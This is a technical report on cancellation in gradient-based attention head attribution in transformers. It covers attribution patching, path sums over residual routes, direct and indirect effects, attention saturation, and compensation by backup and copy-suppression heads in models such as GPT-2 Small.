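# Cancellation in gradient-based attention head attribution

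## What a gradient score for an attention head measures

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its attention heads move information between tokens. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 heads; the largest models have thousands.

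Attention head attribution means estimating how much each head contributes to a particular prediction. The dependable way is to change one head, rerun the model and see how the prediction changes, but this takes a lot of compute when there are many heads and prompts. Gradient methods need less because one backward pass scores every head. Each score is a sum, though, and its positive and negative terms can offset each other. This is called cancellation, and it can give a head that matters a great deal a score near zero.

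### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through alternating attention layers, each made of several heads, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vectors, so every position holds the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

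Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the residual stream vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j and puts the results through a softmax. That gives a weight A_ij, which sets how much position i draws on position j. The head then sums the values v_j with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix W_O:

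output at position i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

This vector, one per token position, is the head output. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. Each head therefore makes a well-defined contribution to the residual stream, which an experimenter can change alone.

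The contribution's later effects are harder to trace, because every later layer receives it as part of its input. It affects the logits directly, and it also changes the outputs of later MLP layers and attention heads. In a later head, it can change the queries or keys, and therefore which positions the head attends to, or the values that the head moves between positions. The changed outputs then feed into the layers after them. Counting by layer, a head with two layers after it has four routes to the prediction: past both, through either one alone, or through both. Each further layer doubles the number. A head in the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small has 23 attention and MLP layers after it, and therefore more than eight million routes.

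### Removing a head, or patching it

The simplest way to test a head is to delete its output. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head output by a gate ξ. With ξ = 1 the model runs as usual, and with ξ = 0 the head adds nothing. The gate has the same effect just before W_O as just after, because multiplying by a matrix is linear. Such gates are common. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) trains one per head to find out which heads a translation model can do without, and *Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits gates anywhere between 0 and 1. Some recent models also have learned gates on head outputs that vary with the input, as the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, but those are part of the model, while the gate here is added by an experimenter.

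Activation patching replaces the head output with a different one instead of deleting it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one activation with the saved version. All later layers recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. The resulting change in the prediction of "Rome" is the total effect of the patch.

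Removal is the special case in which the replacement is all zeros. It disrupts everything the head was doing on that prompt, including any contribution to recognising that the text is English or that a place name should come next. A patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, so a head with the same output on both gets an effect of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, partly because zeros have no special meaning to the model and tend to push it further from its normal states.

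Papers use different sign conventions, so this report fixes one. Let L be the loss, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A score is positive if the intervention raises the loss, which means the head was helping, and negative if the model does better without the head's normal output. Negative scores matter in practice. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 encoder self-attention heads of an English–French translation model in turn, and four of the eight removals that significantly changed translation quality improved it.

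*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention, patching activations from a reference prompt into the prompt on which the behaviour occurs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* patches in the other direction, from the clean prompt into a corrupted one. Its metric is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so a positive number means that the patch restores the right answer.

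### The first-order estimate

Hold the prompt fixed and treat the loss as a function of one head output alone. Write a for the output on this prompt, with the vectors for all token positions strung together, and a′ for the replacement. Patching measures L(a′) − L(a). Now suppose that the output slides gradually from a to a′, passing through a + t(a′ − a) as t goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the loss at the start of the slide changes at the rate (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂L/∂a. If it kept changing at that rate all the way to t = 1, the total change would be

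L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂L/∂a

The right-hand side is the gradient score. It is the change in each number of the head output times the slope of the loss with respect to that number, summed over all the numbers. Nanda named the method attribution patching for the case where a′ comes from another prompt. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) defines the score through the same sliding shift, which also makes the link to the gate easy to see.

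For removal, a′ = 0 and the sliding output is (1 − t)a. That is the head output multiplied by a gate ξ = 1 − t. Michel and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the gate and obtain

∂L/∂ξ = aᵀ ∂L/∂a

Removing the head moves the gate from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the estimated effect of removal is −aᵀ ∂L/∂a, which is the patching formula with a′ = 0. This is the gate derivative with the opposite sign. Michel and colleagues take absolute values, so the sign does not affect their final score. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also connects the gate score to patching. It redefines the gate so that ξ = 0 gives the head's output on a corrupted prompt instead of zeros, and recovers the original score by dropping the corrupted term.

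For example, suppose a head has a two-dimensional output a = (0.5, 0.25) at a single position, and the model has two possible output tokens, one right and one wrong. The right token's logit exceeds the wrong one's by m = a₁ + 2a₂, which here equals 1. The loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = 0.313, and its gradient with respect to the head output is (−0.269, −0.538). On the other prompt, the head output is a′ = (−1, 0).

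| Intervention | Replacement | m afterwards | Loss afterwards | Measured effect | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.313 | +1.000 | +0.538 |
| Removal | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.693 | +0.380 | +0.269 |

The patching score is (−1.5)(−0.269) + (−0.25)(−0.538) = 0.538. Both scores have the right sign but are too small, because the gradient measures only the slope at the starting point, and the loss gets steeper as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. The loss rises by about 0.27 per unit of lost margin at m = 1 and by about 0.73 at m = −1. In a real transformer, curvature also comes from the later layers, each of which responds nonlinearly to the change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that this downstream response is the main source of error in gradient scores.

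In the extreme case, the starting slope is zero, so the estimate is zero too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives an example involving KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far an intervention moves the output distribution from the original. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so it is at its minimum for the unaltered model. The gradient there is zero, and every component gets a score of zero. The ordinary loss and the logit difference do not force the gradient to be zero in this way.

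### What each method costs

For each pair of prompts, patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. The gradient score needs two forward passes, to obtain a and a′, and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradients for all activations, so each head then needs only a subtraction and a dot product. The removal score sets a′ = 0, so it needs no second prompt and only one forward and one backward pass.

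Nanda uses the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position separately takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the gradient method takes the equivalent of about four forward passes and is roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that this comparison slightly overstates the advantage, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then test separate positions only for the heads that matter. That first sweep takes 1,200 forward passes, still 300 times the compute of the gradient method. A full sweep is infeasible for finer components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

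### Why a missed head is worse than a false alarm

Gradient scores take little compute but are inexact, so Kramár and colleagues use them as a filter. They rank components by the absolute value of the score and patch them one at a time, starting with the highest. A false positive is a component with a large score but a small measured effect. Patching it reveals the error and uses one extra forward pass per prompt pair. A false negative, which has a large measured effect but a small score, ranks too low to be patched. Finding it would require patching every component, which the gradient scores were meant to avoid. Nanda likewise writes that false negatives matter "way more" when the scores are used to generate hypotheses for later testing.

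Zhang and Wang report a clear false negative in GPT-2, on the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the name that occurs only once. Head 11 in layer 4, which helps detect the repeated name, ranks 7th by measured patching effect. Its gradient score is too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so an experimenter who patched only the top 20 heads by gradient score would never test it. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which partly accounts for curvature, moves the head up to 12th. Curvature therefore explains a good part of this miss, and a false negative alone does not prove cancellation.

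The asymmetry between false positives and underestimated heads depends on testing components after scoring them. Michel and colleagues delete heads in order of increasing score without testing each one first, and Syed and colleagues keep the top-scoring connections between components as their finished circuit. In both cases, a false positive also goes uncorrected and takes the place of a more useful component, although the procedure still discards the underestimated head.

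Cancellation can produce such underestimates in two ways. Path cancellation occurs within the gradient on a single example, because the backward pass sums the contributions of all routes from the head to the loss, and contributions of opposite sign offset each other. Cancellation across examples occurs later, when a researcher averages signed scores over many examples. A head whose removal raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others can then have an average score near zero.

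## How one gradient adds up a head's downstream paths

Path cancellation comes from applying the chain rule to layers that each add their output to the residual stream. Take a head in layer 1 with two layers after it. Let x₁ be the residual stream after layer 1, with the vectors for all token positions strung together, and let f₂ and f₃ be the functions that the next two layers compute. Then

x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁)

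x₃ = x₂ + f₃(x₂)

Now change the head output by a small amount δ, which changes x₁ by δ too. The change carries on past layer 2, and it also alters what layer 2 adds, by J₂δ, where the matrix J₂ holds the slopes of layer 2's outputs with respect to its inputs. Layer 3 responds to the combined change in the same way. If g is the gradient of the metric with respect to x₃, and I is the identity matrix, the metric changes by

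gᵀ(I + J₃)(I + J₂)δ = gᵀδ + gᵀJ₂δ + gᵀJ₃δ + gᵀJ₃J₂δ

With δ = a′ − a, this is the gradient score. It has one term for each of the four routes past the two layers, and the matrices in a term show which layers the route enters. With more layers there are more brackets to multiply out, and the result is the general rule that Kramár and colleagues give in an appendix. The gradient at a component is the sum, over every subset s of the later layers, of the gradient along the path that enters the layers in s and skips the rest:

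∂L/∂a = Σ_s ∂L_s/∂a

The empty subset is the direct path. Multiplying each path gradient by a′ − a splits the score into the same pieces.

This way of counting paths comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which expands the output of an image classifier into nested terms and labels each path with a string of ones and zeros, one digit per layer. The expansion does not split the output into separate contributions that add up, because a nonlinear f₃ applied to x₁ + f₂(x₁) is not f₃(x₁) plus f₃(f₂(x₁)). The gradient does split exactly into path terms, since each layer enters it only as a matrix, but these terms are only estimates of what a patch would measure.

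The backward pass sums these terms without computing each one separately. It starts with g and works back one layer at a time, replacing the current gradient v with v + J_ℓᵀv, so at every stage v is the sum over all the paths so far. This keeps the compute low, but you can't tell from the final number how large the terms were before they offset each other.

Effects can cancel even within a single path term. Kramár and colleagues treat a whole transformer block, heads and MLP together, as one layer. If one head in layer 3 turns δ into a gain and another turns it into an equal loss, the term for layer 3 is zero. Their correction, GradDrop, removes one layer's gradient at a time, so it cannot separate the two heads' effects.

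Few of the millions of paths probably matter much. Veit and colleagues measured this in a classifier with 54 residual blocks by sending the gradient backward through a random selection of blocks and around all the others. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. More than 95% of the paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, yet paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues cite this work to support their assumption that most components' effects are independent of most layers, but the support is indirect because the networks were image classifiers. Veit and colleagues calculated the total contribution of each path length by multiplying the number of paths by the average size of their gradients. This ignores sign, so the totals don't measure how much the paths cancel each other.

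### Real cancellation

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines the direct and indirect effects that these terms estimate. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter replaces a component's output and keeps all other components at their original values. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the component's original output but gives later components the values they take when that output is replaced. In the path sum, the term for the empty subset estimates the direct effect, and the terms for all other subsets together estimate the indirect effect.

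Direct and indirect effects can easily have opposite signs. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancies. If the two effects were equal in size, the pill would not change a woman's overall risk, even though it would still act on her blood.

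McGrath and colleagues describe a minimal version for networks. Let a component's output x reach the final output y both directly and through a later function f:

y = x + f(x)

If f(x) = −x, the later component cancels whatever the earlier one writes. The derivative of y is 1 − 1 = 0, and changing x by any amount leaves y unchanged. The cancellation is real, and a score of zero is correct because the total effect is zero.

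Their second case is self-repair, in which f is zero when x has its usual value u, and equals u when x is zero. Setting x to zero therefore leaves y unchanged again. As they define it, f jumps at x = u and has no slope there. If f were smoothed to stay flat near u, its slope there would be zero, so the derivative of y would be 1 and the gradient score would be large. That score would be a false positive, because it leaves out the cancellation that occurs when x is patched to zero.

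Whether a correct score of zero is acceptable depends on the researcher's purpose. Kramár and colleagues target the total effect, and concede that it gives little weight to a component when later ones compensate for its loss. The direct effect avoids this problem and is easy to compute for every component at once. But it is zero for any head output at an earlier token position, because information can only move between positions through a later attention head. It would therefore miss every head that only prepares information for other heads.

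### Spurious cancellation

A small score can also be wrong. Kramár and colleagues describe a cancellation false negative as a component whose score is much smaller than its total effect, which is much smaller than its direct effect. The estimate of the direct effect is roughly right, but the estimate of the indirect effect is slightly off. Because the two effects nearly cancel, this small error removes most of the total effect from the score.

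Suppose a head in layer 1 of a four-layer model has the path terms below. We measure effects as the drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, so a positive number means the patch does harm.

| Route after layer 1 | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | +3.0 |
| Through layer 2 only | −1.8 |
| Through layer 3 only | −1.5 |
| Through layers 2 and 3 | +0.4 |
| The four routes that include layer 4 | 0 |
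| Sum (the gradient score) | +0.1 |

The estimated indirect effect is −1.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −2.9. If the direct estimate is exact, the accuracy of the 0.1 score depends on the true indirect effect, which we can measure only by patching.

| True indirect effect | True total effect | Gradient score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | Real cancellation, correct score |
| −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | Score five times too small |
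| −3.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | Wrong sign, and three times too small |

In the second row, the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 0.4, or 16%. That is a modest error for a first-order estimate. In the earlier example of removing a head, the curve of the loss function alone made the score 29% too low. If the indirect effect had reinforced the direct one, with an estimate of +2.9 and a true value of +2.5, the same error would have produced a score of 5.9 instead of the true total of 5.5, which would hardly affect the head's rank.

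The general relation follows in one step. If the direct estimate is exact, the error in the total is the same number as the error in the indirect effect. Dividing both by the size of the total gives

relative error of total = relative error of indirect × |indirect| / |total|

In the second row, 0.16 × 2.5/0.5 = 0.8, so the score misses 80% of the true effect. With an amplification factor of 5, an overestimate of exactly 20% would bring the score to zero. A larger one would reverse the sign, and a much larger one would make the score big again, so the head would rank high for the wrong reason. This type of false negative therefore occurs only when the overestimate falls in a fairly narrow range. Here it must be between 16% and 24% for the score to be at most a fifth of the true total in magnitude. Kramár and colleagues therefore call these false negatives "brittle", and they find that the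 failure depends on the particular prompt pair.

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that divides the size of the second-order Taylor term by the size of the gradient score, so it grows as the gradient score approaches zero. If the second-order term accounts for the whole error in the second row, the reliability score there is 0.4/0.1 = 4. In the first row, which has no error, it would be about zero. The reliability score can therefore tell the two cases apart, unlike the gradient score alone.

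In practice it is less decisive. On Pythia-410M, an open research model, Zhang and Wang flagged every component with a reliability score above 0.3. This caught 89% of the components whose gradient scores were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. The second-order term also takes an extra backward pass for each head. Patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so it is better for a simple check on a single head.

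### The direct effect ratio

To test whether cancellation caused a known false negative, Kramár and colleagues compute the direct effect ratio, which is the size of the direct effect divided by the size of the total effect. The head in the example has a direct effect of 3.0 and a true total of 0.5, so its ratio is 6. When the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total, a ratio above 1 means that the indirect effect opposes the direct one. The ratio differs from the amplification factor by at most 1, because the indirect effect is the total minus the direct effect.

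Cancellation can occur even when the ratio is low. For example, a direct effect of +1 and an indirect effect of −3 give a total of −2 and a ratio of only 0.5, although the direct effect offsets a third of the indirect effect. The ratio also does not detect cancellation among the indirect paths. Kramár and colleagues computed it for three neurons in Pythia-12B that plain gradient scores had missed and GradDrop had recovered, and found values of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two values are good evidence of cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the opposing contributions must all have passed through later layers.

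A high ratio shows that large effects oppose each other, but not whether the gradient got the balance wrong. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 30 and the score is exactly right. Ratios like this also become erratic when the denominator is small. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports a related problem with expressing self-repair as a fraction of a head's direct effect, which often gave extreme values with no useful interpretation. And because the denominator is the measured total effect, computing the ratio requires the patch that gradient scores are supposed to avoid, so the ratio can only help explain a miss after patching has revealed it.

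### When direct and indirect effects do not add up

The example treated the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which need not hold in a nonlinear system. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. The drug does nothing without the activated protein, so its direct effect is zero. The activated protein does nothing without the drug, so the indirect effect is also zero, even though the total effect is a cure.

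To write this down for a head, let Y(a, m) be the metric when the head output is a and the later layers add m. The patch changes a to a′, and the later layers respond by changing m to m′. Then

total = Y(a′, m′) − Y(a, m)

direct = Y(a′, m) − Y(a, m)

indirect = Y(a, m′) − Y(a, m)

and the total equals direct plus indirect plus a remainder, the interaction:

interaction = Y(a′, m′) − Y(a′, m) − Y(a, m′) + Y(a, m)

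Measuring one of the two effects against a different background removes the interaction as a separate term. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out both ways to do this. Defining the indirect effect as the change from Y(a′, m) to Y(a′, m′) includes the interaction in it, so the two effects sum exactly to the total. Defining the direct effect as the change from Y(a, m′) to Y(a′, m′) includes the interaction in the direct effect instead. Both splits are valid, and they can give the same head different direct effects.

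In a transformer, the size of this interaction depends heavily on the metric. The head and all later layers add their outputs to one stream, and McGrath and colleagues show that the logits are linear in those outputs as long as the scale of the final normalisation step stays fixed. If the metric is the logit difference and that scale is fixed, the interaction is zero and the figures in the example add exactly. The figures don't add exactly if the metric is the loss. Suppose the model starts with a logit difference of 1, a direct effect lowers it by 3.0, and an indirect effect raises it by 2.5.

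| Change applied | Logit difference | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.313 | |
| Direct only | −2.0 | 2.127 | +1.814 |
| Indirect only | 3.5 | 0.030 | −0.284 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.474 | +0.161 |

The magnitudes of the direct and indirect effects on the loss sum to 1.530, nearly ten times the total effect of 0.161. The direct effect ratio is about 11 for the loss, compared with 6 for the logit difference. The two effects oppose each other in the same way under both metrics, but direct effect ratios from studies that use different metrics are not comparable.

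### What counts as the true total

So far we have treated the measured effect of a patch as the correct value for a gradient score to match. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The paper compares patching from the reference prompt into the clean run with patching from the clean prompt into the reference run. The head's output changes by the same amount in both cases, but everything that bypasses the head, including the other heads in its layer, is in a different state.

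They measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The task was again to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once, and the reference prompts contained no repeated name. Below, a positive number means the head's clean output favours the correct name.

| Head | Effect in the clean run | Effect in the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | +0.29 | +2.58 |
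| Layer 9, head 6 | −0.47 | +1.09 |
| Layer 4, head 11 | +0.45 | 0.00 |

Head 9 in layer 9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads in the reference run but ranks only 12th in the clean run. The effect of head 6 in the same layer changes sign between the two runs. Head 11 in layer 4, the false negative that Zhang and Wang found, matters in the clean run but has no effect in the reference run, which has no repeated name for it to help detect.

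The gap between the two columns is the interaction between the head and its bypass when the whole prompt changes. In the previous subsection, the gap was the interaction between a head's direct contribution and the responses of later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "total effect" for the effect of swapping the whole prompt, while in work on gradient scores it usually means the effect of replacing one component.

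They prove that the interaction equals δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the head output, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the metric with respect to the residual stream. The leading error of a gradient score has a similar form, ½ δ_Mᵀ H δ_M, but involves only the head's own change. Both vanish if everything downstream is linear. In a real model, though, a gradient score can be accurate for a head with a large interaction, because it only has to predict the effect of a patch in one run, with the bypass held fixed.

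A patch in a specified run on a specified pair of prompts therefore still has one exact total effect, and the distinction between real and spurious cancellation still holds. A gradient from the clean run estimates the first column of the table, so it should be checked against that column. Checking it against the second would count the interaction as an error in the gradient. However, the finding weakens the case for calling a head unimportant because its total effect is small. If real cancellation makes a head's effect small in the clean run, the same head may have a large effect when other parts of the model are in a different state.

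How much this matters depends on the prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in GPT-2 Small's prompts, the rankings of heads by the two effects correlated at 0.92. When they drew new names throughout, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. The interaction was negligible in 99 of 129 small transformers from a benchmark of models compiled from hand-written programs, so tests on such models may give overly favourable results.

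Components can also interact when they are patched together. In GPT-2 Small, patching the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, because the 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is patched. Exact total effects for single heads would not have predicted this, so a method that removes many heads at once can be wrong even if it uses exact scores.

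### Saturated attention

A near-zero score can also arise without any cancellation. Kramár and colleagues distinguish path cancellation from attention saturation, in which a softmax output is so close to 0 or 1 that its slope is almost zero. When only one key changes, the attention weight A on that key follows an S-shaped curve in the key's score, with slope A(1 − A). Suppose the key's score starts 6 units above its competitors, giving a weight of 0.9975, and a patch moves it to 6 units below, giving 0.0025. The weight falls by 0.995. But the slope at the start is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate for the 12-unit change is a fall of 0.03, which is more than thirty times too small.

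In path cancellation, large gradient terms offset each other, so removing some of them exposes the rest, whereas in saturation the terms themselves are close to zero and removing others does not restore them. Kramár and colleagues treat saturation separately by recomputing the attention weights exactly for a patched query or key and using the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. The method still uses a single gradient for the later layers, so their contributions can cancel as before.

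A head's output does not pass through that head's own softmax, but it does feed the queries and keys of later heads. If a later head's softmax is saturated, the gradient misses most of the effect that passes through it, which can cause spurious cancellation. Suppose a head has a true direct effect of +3.0 and true indirect effects of −2.9 through one layer and +0.4 through a saturated head in another. The gradient includes the first two effects but almost none of the third, so the score is about 0.1 when the total effect is 0.5.

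## Opposing downstream effects observed in trained models

Most of the evidence that later components counteract earlier heads comes from removing heads, not from gradients. This evidence applies to gradient scores only if the counteraction begins with the first small change in the head's output. Let r(t) be a later component's contribution to the right answer as the head's output moves from its normal value at t = 0 to its replacement at t = 1. Removal measures r(1) − r(0), but the gradient depends only on the slope of r at t = 0. Three hypothetical components, each of which restores 0.5 logits after the head is removed, illustrate the difference.

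| Later component | Before | After | Compensation in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor, r = −0.5(1 − t) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradual backup, r = 0.5t | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delayed backup, r = 0 until t = 0.5, then rising | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

A backup component that contributes nothing on the normal run can still affect the gradient. A component may also lower the right answer's logit for reasons unrelated to the head, in which case the slope of its effect with respect to the head's output is zero.

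The delayed backup makes the head's score too large, as in the self-repair example in the previous section, so this kind of compensation can't explain why an important head scores near zero.

### Name movers, negative name movers and backups

The name-completion task from the previous sections is usually called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the 26-head circuit mentioned earlier, which performs this task in GPT-2 Small. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice.

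Three name movers (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10) attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Two negative name movers (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11) attend to the same name and lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. When no heads are knocked out, four of these eight already behave much like name movers, two copy both names, and two favour the repeated name.

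These experiments compare only a head's normal output with its replacement, so they do not measure the slope. They do suggest that downstream effects can strongly oppose a single head's contribution. Wang and colleagues found that head 6 in layer 9 raises the logit difference through routes that avoid later heads, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its total effect in the clean run as −0.47. Responses in later heads apparently outweigh this name mover's contribution through the other routes.

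### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that when earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict a token that already occurs in the text, head 7 in layer 10 attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head lowers the logit of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they deleted everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output distribution remained, averaged over ordinary web text.

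Copy suppression compensates for a missing name mover because the suppressing heads lower a name's logit less when earlier heads no longer predict that name. McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. They lowered the correct name's logit on the normal run, and lowered it less after the ablation. The backup heads had mostly contributed little before the ablation.

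The weights suggest that negative heads and backup heads depend on the name movers even when nothing is removed. McDougall and colleagues multiplied a name mover's output matrix by the query and key matrices of later heads. They found that negative heads attend more to a name that the name mover copies, while backup heads attend less to it. A gradient should therefore reflect the suppression at least partly. It may miss much of the backup response if a backup head's attention to the name starts near zero, where the softmax is almost flat. The weights also don't fully explain the backup heads, because removing the correct name's direction from the name movers' output changed most of them very little. They must respond to something else in that output.

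The negative heads also oppose each other. When head 7 in layer 10 lowers a token's logit, head 10 in layer 11 has less to suppress. This interaction explains up to half of the layer 10 head's indirect effect on the loss.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and called it the Hydra effect. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts. They did this for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

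Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

The balance between the two responses shifts with depth. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers, and it accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed. The reduced suppression by MLP layers resembles the first row of the table above, and a gradient would probably reflect it. The larger contribution from layer 20 could be a gradual or a delayed backup. McGrath and colleagues describe the effects as approximately linear, but they fitted their regression across different prompts, with a complete ablation on each. The regression shows that compensation grows with the direct effect,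 but not that half an ablation on one prompt produces half the compensation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used up to a million tokens of the kind of text the models were trained on. For many heads in later layers, the logit of the correct token fell by less than the head's direct effect. The difference varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

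Part of the compensation involves no other head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head whose output agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the scale falls to S′ and everything that remains is amplified. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale, and nothing else responds, then

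Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 1, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 1.02 = −0.72, so a 2% change in scale offsets 28% of the loss of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, on the tokens where that effect is largest, though they treat this figure as only a rough indication.

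An ordinary backward pass differentiates through the normalisation, so the gradient includes this compensation. In the path sum, the compensation is part of g, the gradient with respect to the final residual stream, so it reduces the direct term even before the effects of later layers are counted.

Rushing and Nanda also examined neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M after ablating a head just before it. The neuron that compensated the most usually contributed negatively on the normal run, and this negative contribution shrank after the ablation. This again fits the suppressor pattern, although they did not vary the size of the change. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

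### Evidence from newer models

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text, without removing any model components. They treat attention and MLP together as one layer. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two additions point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi do not show this pattern.

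They also computed J, the next layer's slope matrix in the path sum. Along the directions in which the earlier layer writes most strongly, the next layer's response clusters around −1 and +0.5. Where the response is −1, the factor I + J becomes 1 − 1 = 0 along that direction, so the path through the next layer cancels the path that skips it in the gradient of an unmodified run.

This is the most direct evidence for path cancellation among these studies, but it covers only the fifty strongest directions, which account for a little over 15% of the variance in the earlier layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues also average J with its transpose, which captures the response along the original direction but not what the layer writes in other directions. They did not test single heads. Most of the opposition comes from MLP layers, whose outputs oppose those of earlier attention and MLP layers,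 while attention layers tend to reinforce one another.

Whether a slope predicts the response to a full change depends on what happens between a small change and the full one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons account for roughly half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured the contributions of later units, including single neurons and directions within heads.

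Of the 81 units that the change could reach, 68 responded linearly with a reliable slope, and the slopes showed that 52 of these opposed the original signal. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the two held-out steps in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the change could reach also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

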